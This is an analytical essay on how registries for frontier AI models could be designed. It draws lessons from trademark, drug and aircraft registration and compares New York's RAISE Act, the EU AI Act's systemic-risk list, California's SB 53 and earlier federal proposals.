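# Designing registries for AI models and agents, with lessons from trademarks, drugs and aircraft

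## What a registry does and what is proposed for AI

A registry is an official or shared list of things or persons, with rules about who must be on it and what each entry must record. Governments keep registries of companies, land, cars, pesticides, doctors and securities offerings, among other things. A car's entry links a number plate to a keeper. A company's entry gives the name and address of someone who accepts legal papers for it, so that someone can sue it without first tracking down the shareholders. The legal scholar Hadfield, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), traces registries to states that needed to know whom and what to tax, and cites as an early example the surnames that Qin rulers in China imposed on their population from the fourth century BCE.

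Since 2023 Hadfield and others have argued that the most capable AI models should be registered, and several governments have begun to write this requirement into law. How much an AI registry can achieve, and how much harm it can do, depends largely on what an entry means. An entry may record only that a model exists and who is responsible for it, or it may also carry an official judgement that the model is fit for use, which is much more demanding to request and to grant.

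### Listing, licence and approval

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished three ways a state can regulate occupations. Under registration, people who engage in an activity must put their names on an official list, and the state cannot refuse anyone willing to do so. Under certification, the state vouches for a skill and reserves a title for those who have it, as with certified public accountants, but anyone else may offer the same service. Under licensing, a person must satisfy an authority before starting work, and anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail. Friedman's example of useful registration is the taxi driver, whose number hangs in the cab so that a passenger he robs can identify him, though it is not evidence that he drives well.

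Similar distinctions apply to products. A listing is an entry based on the word of the registrant, the person or company that files it and answers for it. The registry does not judge whether the product is safe or lawful. A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. An approval is an authority's decision, after review, that a particular product may be sold or used.

A scheme's official label is a poor guide to whether it is a listing or an approval. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish registration from licensing by the burden on the firm and the regulator's aim. A licence usually follows substantial review, while registration is "more like a check-the-box activity" that lets the government keep watch and respond when something goes wrong. Yet, as they point out, the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers"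 a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits, so that registration is an approval. A listing can also carry harsh penalties. Anyone who agrees to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days, and wilful failure can bring five years in prison. This is still a listing because the department does not decide whether the agent should represent the client.

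### A trademark, a drug and an aircraft

In the United States, a company that wants to register a brand name applies to the Patent and Trademark Office. The application identifies the owner, shows the mark and lists the goods or services it covers under numbered classes. The applicant must already use the mark in commerce or declare a genuine intention to. An examining attorney then searches for earlier marks that buyers might confuse with the new one, checks for other bars (a word that merely describes the product, for example) and refuses the application if an objection stands. If the attorney approves the mark, the office publishes it in its weekly gazette, and anyone who expects harm from the registration has thirty days to oppose it or ask for more time. The office then registers the mark, though an applicant who has not yet used it must first prove use. Between the fifth and sixth years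 after registration, the owner must swear that the mark is still in use and supply an example, and must do so again every ten years when renewing the registration. An owner who misses a deadline and the six-month grace period after it loses the registration.

Listing a drug with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much simpler. Whoever owns or operates a plant that makes, repacks or relabels drugs registers the plant and lists each product it handles for sale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Foreign and Domestic Establishment Registration and Listing for Human Drugs* (2016), the agency uses registration to learn who is doing the work and where, and listing to keep a current inventory. According to the FDA's *Electronic Drug Registration and Listing Instructions*, the firm's name appears online within 24 business hours of a successful filing, and the entry expires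 at the end of the next calendar year. Each product also carries a National Drug Code, a ten-digit number in three parts. The FDA assigns the part that identifies the firm, and the firm picks the parts for the product and the package. None of these steps tests whether the drug works. The agency reviews the evidence of safety and effectiveness, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label in a separate application for approval. According to the FDA's *National Drug Code Database Background Information*, one field of the drug directory links the two systems. A number there identifies the approved application, and the word "Other" signals that the product may lack approval.

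A civil aircraft needs a registration certificate and an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. To register it, the owner sends the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an application and evidence of ownership, such as a bill of sale, and receives the certificate and the "N-number" that the aircraft must display. Registry staff check that the owner is eligible, which broadly means a US citizen, a permanent resident or a qualifying US company, and that the aircraft is not on another country's register. They do not inspect the aircraft. Federal law bars the use of the registration certificate as evidence in an ownership dispute, and the certificate lapses after seven years unless the owner renews it. Other FAA staff assess safety. They approve the design through a type certificate, then issue an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft, which stays in force only while the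 owner keeps up the required maintenance.

Drug and aircraft registries record identity separately from any judgement of safety. Entry is quick because there is little to dispute. An unapproved drug or an aircraft unfit to fly can stay on the record, with an owner the authorities can find, and these are the entries they are most likely to need. The trademark office does examine applications before registering them, but it examines the claim to a name, not the quality of the goods. The separation has a further advantage for AI, because nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a highly capable model is safe, whereas a company can already file the developer's name, the amount of computing used in training and the release date.

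### The proposals for AI models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a national registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, set slightly above GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and its abilities had startled governments. According to Hadfield and her colleagues, officials knew about such models only what the companies chose to disclose, and each company could only guess what its rivals were building. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell the registry, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful for developers and for corporate, individual and government customers. A developer that made a deceptive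 filing would lose at least its registration.

Hadfield later explained that she and her co-authors set the threshold at the point where the state loses track of the technology, without claiming that danger begins there. On that reasoning, a government need not first decide whether Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear a catastrophe, or Yann LeCun, who finds the fear ridiculous, are right. Hadfield also wants registration for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme for them by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach.

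*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of a model registry into a design. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the report is better read as the same group developing its own proposal than as independent support.

In this design, a developer must register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues rejected an earlier deadline because developers cannot yet report a model's capabilities or final computing use during training, and because laboratories build many versions that they never release. They concede that a model could do harm before release, through a loss of control during testing or the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and they think governments should eventually have some view of development. The current proposal does not cover a powerful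 model that a company keeps for its own use.

A model qualifies if it exceeds any one of four thresholds. The main one is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which a legal duty applies, here 10^26. The others are 10^14 tokens (fragments of text) of training data, 10^12 parameters active while the model runs, and 10^23 operations for a model that has mainly learned from data on subjects such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or has been shown to make such work easier. The thresholds were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation.

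They also want the entry to be minimal. It would hold:

- the developer's identity and contact details
- the model's size, openness, architecture, hardware and computing use
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- security measures, a plain-language account of uses, and monitoring after release
- the results of any evaluations the developer has run

The proposed AI registry would require more information than the word "minimal" suggests. A drug's entry in the FDA directory, by comparison, consists mostly of names, codes, ingredients, strengths and package sizes. The proposal limits the burden on developers by having them report what they already know, without running any tests for the registry, though this means a company that tests little has little to report.

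McKernon and colleagues propose two ways for a registry to keep up with fast-changing models. The first is to let a developer file once for a family of related models, describe its most capable member on each measure, and add later versions by name only. GPT-3, for example, began as eight related models and has since grown to at least fifty, and a full filing for each would be too much work for everyone involved. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's best by a margin such as 20 per cent in size, computing or data, or if it arrived too long after the first registration (the paper gives both two and three years as the limit). To discourage developers from putting all their models in one family, every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one. The second proposal is to require developers to confirm or correct each entry twice a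 year. They thought the quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department was then considering would burden laboratories too much, and that yearly ones would leave the record out of date.

Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could search to see whether a given model is registered. Business users need that search because the main sanction is a duty on them to check registration, with fines on developers as a secondary sanction. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a mandatory safety standard. McKernon and colleagues regard both as good tools for mature industries, where people understand the risks and the remedies, but judge that AI safety testing has not reached that stage.

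### What the registry is for

The proposed registry has four purposes. It would let officials see what the leading models can do and forecast what is coming. It would make rules about certain models easier to enforce, since officials would know which models a rule covers and whom to call. It would help with writing new rules, because a government that can sort models by capability or openness can write a law for the few that need one. It would also build expertise in the public service, as staff would learn from reading the filings. For this last reason, the proposal would have a government agency run the registry itself. As a warning against handing the job to outsiders, it cites the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers certify parts of their own work and the failures at Boeing that followed.

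Guha and colleagues are more sceptical, but they make a good argument for the second purpose. Accident reports are of little use unless officials can tell when two of them concern the same system, and a registry gives each system a name. They are less enthusiastic about visibility on its own. Registries cost money to run and police, and they think the benefit is clearest when the information feeds a decision that the government has to make. The 2023 proposal, which shares a co-author (Cuéllar) with their paper, does point to such decisions, including how to enforce export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. Giving officials what Hadfield calls a "landscape view" is a weaker reason for a registry unless somebody would act differently after seeing it.

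Their other objections concern the quality of the information. Officials can verify many of a developer's claims only through audits that they may have neither the staff nor the power to carry out. A size threshold misses small models that clever training has made capable. Heavy duties could also fall on the academic and open-source researchers who produce much of what outsiders know about large models, which would leave the government knowing less. McKernon and colleagues answer the last objection by setting the threshold so high that only a handful of companies reach it. This misses more of the capable small models, though their lower threshold for dangerous subjects catches some of them. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) goes further and calls the model itself a poor target, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. Hadfield replies that a registry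 is a base that a government can extend as it learns. This is reasonable for small models but less so for systems, where the thing to register would change.

### Theft, licensing and false assurance

A register of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would gather in one place information that rival firms and hostile states would want. Its proponents acknowledge this danger. McKernon and colleagues mention the location of data centres, the names of people with access to a model, details of its structure, and test results that could show a malicious reader how to misuse it. They propose strict confidentiality and recognised information security standards. The 2023 proposal adds the most important safeguard, keeping the weights at the company, so anyone who broke into the register would get descriptions of models but not the models themselves. Some of those descriptions would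 still help an attacker, especially those of how a company protects its weights. It would be safer for an entry to give only a level on a standard security scale, and McKernon and colleagues already recommend that governments adopt such a scale.

The fear that registration leads to licensing goes back to Friedman, who argued that registration of occupations "tends to be the first step toward certification and licensure". He reasoned that established practitioners care far more about the rules of their trade than their scattered customers do, and gain when entry gets harder, so they press for each extension of the rules. There is at least a hint of this in AI, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the US Senate in 2023, when his company led the field.

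McKernon and colleagues reply that they do not intend the registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and that further rules should follow only where evidence shows a need. This is a fair statement of intent but a weak prediction, because their report lists licensing, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the things a registry would make possible, and the 2023 proposal calls registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where the public wants it. Lawmakers can write limits on further regulation into the law that creates the registry. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, notes that a US executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators, expressly forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

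Hadfield wants buyers to verify a model's registration, perhaps every time their software calls on it, so that an official who suspends the entry can quickly halt the model's use. She presents this as an off-switch for serious risks. But registration in Friedman's sense gives the state no power to refuse. If nobody may lawfully use an unregistered model, an authority that can withdraw an entry on safety grounds has much of a licensor's power, though it would exercise that power after release instead of before. Whether this is acceptable depends on the grounds for suspension, the proof required and the right of appeal, which a listing scheme normally does not need to settle.

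Drug regulation offers the most direct evidence of the danger of false assurance. Under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, a firm that suggests a drug is approved because it is on the FDA's list commits misbranding, an offence in itself. Sellers still try to imply approval, and the FDA warns buyers of medical devices that the words "FDA Registered" on a website may be there to mislead them. It has also found firms issuing "registration certificates" with an unauthorised copy of its logo and has asked them to stop.

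McKernon and colleagues worry that mandatory tests could lead to "safety-washing", since a model that passes a weak test may look safe. They do not list this among the risks of the registry itself, and they recommend giving registered developers a symbol or logo to show the public, which they describe at one point as a "stamp of approval". The FDA has to spend time telling people that registration is not approval. The search page they also propose would let customers check whether a developer is registered and would be much less useful to advertisers.

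## What frontier AI laws require developers to register

New York will have a register of frontier AI developers from 1 January 2027. It will collect much less information than the one McKernon and colleagues designed. Companies must identify themselves and their owners and provide a contact, but need not list the models they have built. In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of each model above a compute threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. California and Illinois regulate much the same companies as New York but don't keep a register.

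### Who must file in New York

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, printed in a bill in the New York State Senate's archive, replaced the whole article and moved the start date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

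Whether a company must register depends on the model it trains and on its revenue. Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

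The developer must also have used that much computing itself, or have begun a training run in which it intends to. This excludes a firm that lightly adjusts someone else's frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models are also excluded. Cloud providers and app makers therefore have nothing to file unless they also train frontier models. Because the definition covers intended computing, a company becomes a frontier developer and takes on the duty when it starts a large enough run, months before it has a model to release.

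Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a parent with it, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell does not, even if its models are big. It still has to publish a report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it will not appear in the state's registry. Revenue is a fair measure of who can afford the paperwork but a poor measure of whose models the state should know about, because officials are most likely to overlook companies such as investor-funded laboratories in their first years.

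The article applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which in practice should cover any model that New Yorkers can use. It exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI.

### What the company must disclose

Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains the registration duty, although the word "registration" appears in it only once, in passing. The section calls the filing a "disclosure statement". Without a current one, and without paying a share of the regulator's costs, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state. The statement must give:

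- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its principal owners
- a first, second and third contact, with the first responsible for receiving questions from the state and other government bodies

If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did so in the preceding five years. A beneficial owner is whoever really holds the stake, even if the shares are in another name. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement need only name current owners of 50 per cent or more.

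Few listed companies have a majority shareholder, so when a developer is a subsidiary of a listed group, its statement will usually name only the parent. This gap matters less because US securities law already requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly. No comparable public record exists for private companies, so their statements will give New York new information.

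These items are a minimum. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", the unit in the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the scheme. Section 1429 also lets the office consider further reporting requirements by regulation. Officials could probably add a list of models to the form without new legislation.

Article 44-B does not provide for a review of the statement before it takes effect, and it lists no grounds on which the office could refuse one. In Friedman's terms, this is registration. The ban on operating without a current statement gives it some of the force of a licence, but a company can always comply by completing the form and paying.

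A statement lasts two years, but the company must renew it sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A new investor with 6 per cent of a private laboratory would presumably trigger a renewal. Releasing a new model would not, because the statement contains nothing about models. Transferring an existing model does trigger a renewal, though the form has no place to record which model was transferred.

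Registrants also pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering the whole article, including incident reporting. The department divides these costs "pro rata" among the large developers, but the section gives no formula, so the department will have to decide whether to divide them equally, by revenue or in some other way.

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, leaving out their contact details. It is unclear what else the list will include. Excluding contact details would be unnecessary if the list held only company names, which suggests that lawmakers at least considered publishing addresses and owners. The article exempts incident reports and certain risk assessments from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request one, subject to that law's ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade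 secrets.

### What New York learns about each model

Developers publish information about individual models on their own websites. Under section 1421, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the long document that laboratories tend to release with a new model, meets the requirement if it includes this information.

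These reports are useful to readers but are a poor substitute for register entries. They will appear on several companies' websites in several formats, without a shared numbering system for models. They need not give the model's size, the computing used to train it or the source of its training data, which are the core of the entry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe and justify the omissions and keep the full text for five years. Each large developer also decides, in a safety framework it writes itself, how much a model must change before it needs a new report.

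The lack of model entries could make incident reports harder to use. Section 1422 requires the state to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not name the model. Officials may therefore struggle to match reports about the same system, a task that Guha and colleagues thought a registry would make easier. A developer will surely name its own model, but a member of the public may know only the name of an app, and the office will have no index linking apps to models.

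New York goes further than McKernon and colleagues in one respect, by covering models that a company keeps for its own use. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another schedule the office agrees to. The office must restrict these summaries to authorised staff. Officials will learn only about assessments that a company chooses to carry out. However, the company must describe in its safety framework how it handles this risk, and the attorney general can sue if it does not follow that framework.

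### The fines for failing to register

The largest fines in New York's law, up to $1 million for a single violation and $3 million for repeat offences, are in a different section from the registration requirement, and it is uncertain whether they apply to a company that has only failed to register. Press coverage has nonetheless linked them to registration. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, reported that developers must register by 1 January "with fines reaching $1 million for a single violation".

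Under a separate penalty in Section 1428, the office may, after notice and a hearing, charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information in it. A full year of noncompliance would cost $365,000. The office may also charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean either collecting the unpaid share of costs or doubling it.

The larger fines come from section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). It allows the attorney general to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Four kinds of conduct qualify:

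- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the article requires
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the company's safety framework
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow the company's own framework

Section 1427 does not mention registration by name, so it covers a failure to file only if a disclosure statement is a document that the company must "transmit". Wiley reads it that way, and the wording supports this reading well. Section 1427 covers any document required "under this article", and section 1428 is part of the article. Section 1428 also describes its daily penalty as additional to any other penalty the article imposes, which is hard to explain if failing to file could never lead to another penalty.

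A company could also argue against a large fine. Section 1428 refers to statements that companies "file", whereas sections 1421 and 1422 use "publish" and "transmit" for safety frameworks, model reports and risk summaries. The legislature also set a modest daily penalty for failing to file, and courts often give a specific provision priority over a general one. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the article defines large developers and frontier models, not large frontier models. A court would probably overlook this drafting error.

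Wiley's reading seems the better one, though no court can rule on it until the law takes effect. Even on that reading, $1 million is the maximum, a judge would adjust the penalty for severity, and filing a form late is about the mildest violation possible. Only the $1,000-a-day penalty clearly applies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the larger sums as caps on the attorney general's civil actions, and the office's penalties as a separate power over disclosure and assessments.

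### The portal

Governor Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that New York would begin directing large developers to register in November, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The office that would receive the filings got its first full-time employee the same day, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it.

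Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the registrants. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company, and the portal is behind a login, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted two days after the launch. The list that the office has to publish will be the first evidence of how the scheme works.

A spokesperson declined to give specifics when asked what the state would do about companies that do not register, according to Chip Dispatch. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, led by Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in James's office. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring.

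Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University alongside the portal, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. According to *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026), the centre is tasked with testing frontier systems independently and will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. It is the part of New York's system that could assess whether a model is safe, but Article 44-B does not make a company's registration depend on the results.

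### The European Union's list of systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties to test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against theft. Under Article 51 a model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of New York's threshold, and there is no minimum revenue. The EU can therefore reach both smaller models and poorer companies. (The EU database for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is a separate scheme.)

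Article 52 sets out how a model enters the class. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers plan and pay for a large training run's computing in advance, so this deadline can fall well before training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, but the article does not require the provider to disclose who owns it.

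A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that, as an exception, the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks even though it is above the threshold. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

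If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include a model's size, abilities and number of users. This partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss small but capable models, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. However, it must first find out about the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

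A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the request fails, it must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives this right only for models that the Commission designated under the annex criteria, not for those whose providers notified the Commission because they crossed the threshold and then unsuccessfully contested the classification. As computing gets cheaper, models near the threshold today will look ordinary, so their providers seem to have at least as good a case for reassessment.

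The Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list and doesn't specify what an entry must contain, so a bare list of names would satisfy it. An entry will still mean more than one in New York, because it records that a model met a legal test or that the Commission decided to treat it as if it had, and that status brings the provider extra duties. This differs from both a listing and an approval, because the Commission judges how much risk a model might pose but does not find that the model is fit for sale. A company would find it hard to advertise being on the list as an endorsement.

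### Laws without a register

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers almost the same companies as the RAISE Act. Its definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and count later fine-tuning in the same way. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, two-year renewal or list of registrants. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance, Chip Dispatch reports.

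Comparing California with New York shows what registration adds. California officials can work out which companies their law covers by reading the news, since very few firms can afford a training run large enough to be covered. But they don't have sworn statements, filed in advance, of practical details such as which legal entity is responsible and whom to call. Those details would help in an emergency, but the gain is small. New York could have gained more, with little extra effort, by asking each registrant to name its models.

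The federal government nearly set up a model-level system, then abandoned it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on very large computing clusters and on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports on models were to cover training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter, including plans for training runs in the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

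The rule would have given the federal government much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted, and earlier, because it applied to planned training as well as to release. The answers would have been confidential, with no public list. Since then federal policy has relied on voluntary arrangements such as the June 2026 order that Koonin describes. Wiley sees tension between New York's RAISE Act and the Trump administration's effort to replace differing state laws with a federal one. The act lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting duty, but not in place of the disclosure statement. A new federal reporting system would therefore not by itself end registration in New York unless Congress overrode state law.

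Two Asian laws require filings but don't create a frontier register like New York's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of systems above a compute threshold to manage safety risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies with no address in the country must also appoint a local representative and report the appointment, which serves a similar purpose to New York's list of contacts. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, requires providers to classify their own systems by risk and notify the science ministry of those rated medium or high risk. Because this duty depends on how risky a system's use is, it covers many products far from the frontier.

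The table compares the American and European schemes. The last column describes the 2024 federal proposal, which never took effect.

| | New York, Article 44-B | EU, Articles 51 and 52 | California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | US federal proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, affiliates included | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Nobody; large developers publish and report | Companies training models above 10^26 operations, or holding very large clusters |
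| What is registered | The company, its addresses, owners and contacts | Each model | Nothing; frameworks and model reports go on company websites | Training runs, models and clusters |
| When | By 1 January 2027, then before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will | Model reports by the time of deployment | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |
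| Who checks | Nobody before the entry takes effect; the office can penalise false statements later | The Commission, which rules on objections and can designate models itself | Independent auditors in Illinois | The Commerce Department, through follow-up questions |
| What is public | A list of companies that have filed, without contact details | A list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Nothing |
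| What lapses | The statement, after two years or on a material change | Nothing automatically; providers of designated models can seek reassessment after six months | No entry to lapse | No entry to lapse; companies would have filed again each quarter |

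## What is registered and who answers for it

A registry needs a rule for what counts as one entry, and that rule determines which changes it records. New York keeps one entry per company, so a change involving a model alters the entry only if the model's owner changes. The European Union lists models, so it has the harder problem of deciding when an altered model becomes a different one. Trademark, drug and aircraft registries each solved this problem differently, depending on what their users need to trace.

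### Airframes, drug codes and brand names

Each aircraft registry entry tracks one physical aircraft. According to the Government Accountability Office's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), the FAA's public data include each aircraft's make, model, serial number, N-number and registration status, and the owner's name and address. The manufacturer assigns the serial number, which stays with the airframe for life. The N-number can change, for instance at the owner's request. Replacing an engine does not create a new aircraft, so the same entry continues through decades of alterations.

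A drug entry covers a formulation, so millions of identical tablets share one National Drug Code. A firm needs a new product code if it changes the active ingredient, the strength or the dosage form, but only a new package code if it sells the same tablets in a bigger bottle. The directory does not track individual batches, which manufacturers identify with lot numbers printed on the package.

A trademark entry covers a sign used on particular goods or services. One company can own the word "Delta" for taps while another owns it for air travel. The owner can change the product's recipe without telling the trademark office, and needs a new application only to change the sign substantially or to cover more goods or services.

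The names that AI companies give their models work much like trademarks. A customer who sends requests to a named model over the internet sees the same name from month to month, while the developer may have replaced the weights behind it. Someone investigating an accident needs something closer to a drug code, which would show what the user was actually getting on the day. An entry for each physical copy, as with aircraft, would make little sense for weights, because anyone who has the file can duplicate it exactly. (Copies of a running agent raise separate problems, covered under the registration of agents.)

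### When a changed model becomes a new one

A developer can train a released model further on new data, fine-tune it for a specific purpose such as programming, or compress it by storing the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If the weights are public, outsiders can do this too.

An entry for the developer does not record these changes, but it takes little work to maintain and gives officials a contact. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would follow New York in requiring large developers to register, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

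The EU's unit is the model, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define broadly. A model begins with the start of its developer's large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this definition because techniques such as compression, merging weights and training one model on another's outputs make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act on this basis.

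A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing that was, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model. Its duties cover only its own modification, so it must document the data it added, for example, but not the data the original developer used. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

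Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the one-third test never applies to the original developer. A laboratory could use as much computing on reinforcement learning after release as it did on pre-training and still have the same model, while an outsider who used half as much would have a new one. The original developer must already assess the model's risks throughout its life, so a new entry would add no new duty, whereas nobody would have that duty for an outsider's version unless the outsider took it on. The rule makes sense for allocating responsibility but is a poor way to label versions. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date but has to show it to the EU's AI Office only on request, so an update may leave no trace on the published list.

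The one-third figure is also too high to catch many of the changes that matter. The Commission reasons that a modification of that size will usually change a model's behaviour significantly, and concedes that few modifications currently reach it. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), another law firm commentary, from Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly made material changes to models' capabilities by fine-tuning public weights, using modest data sets and far less than a third of the original computing.

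A test based on behaviour would catch these cases. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that EU law leaves open both what a model is and how much change creates a new one. It describes a 2025 proposal to decide when a modified model is new by measuring, directly or through proxies, how far its behaviour has changed. This is the right thing to measure, but it takes more work than counting operations, and two testers could disagree. A registry could still use it as a second trigger, so that a developer must file again if it finds a large jump in a dangerous ability, however little computing the change took.

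Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to an AI system in a sensitive use, such as hiring, produces a legally new system, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). The new system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The EU's rules for machinery similarly count a change as substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

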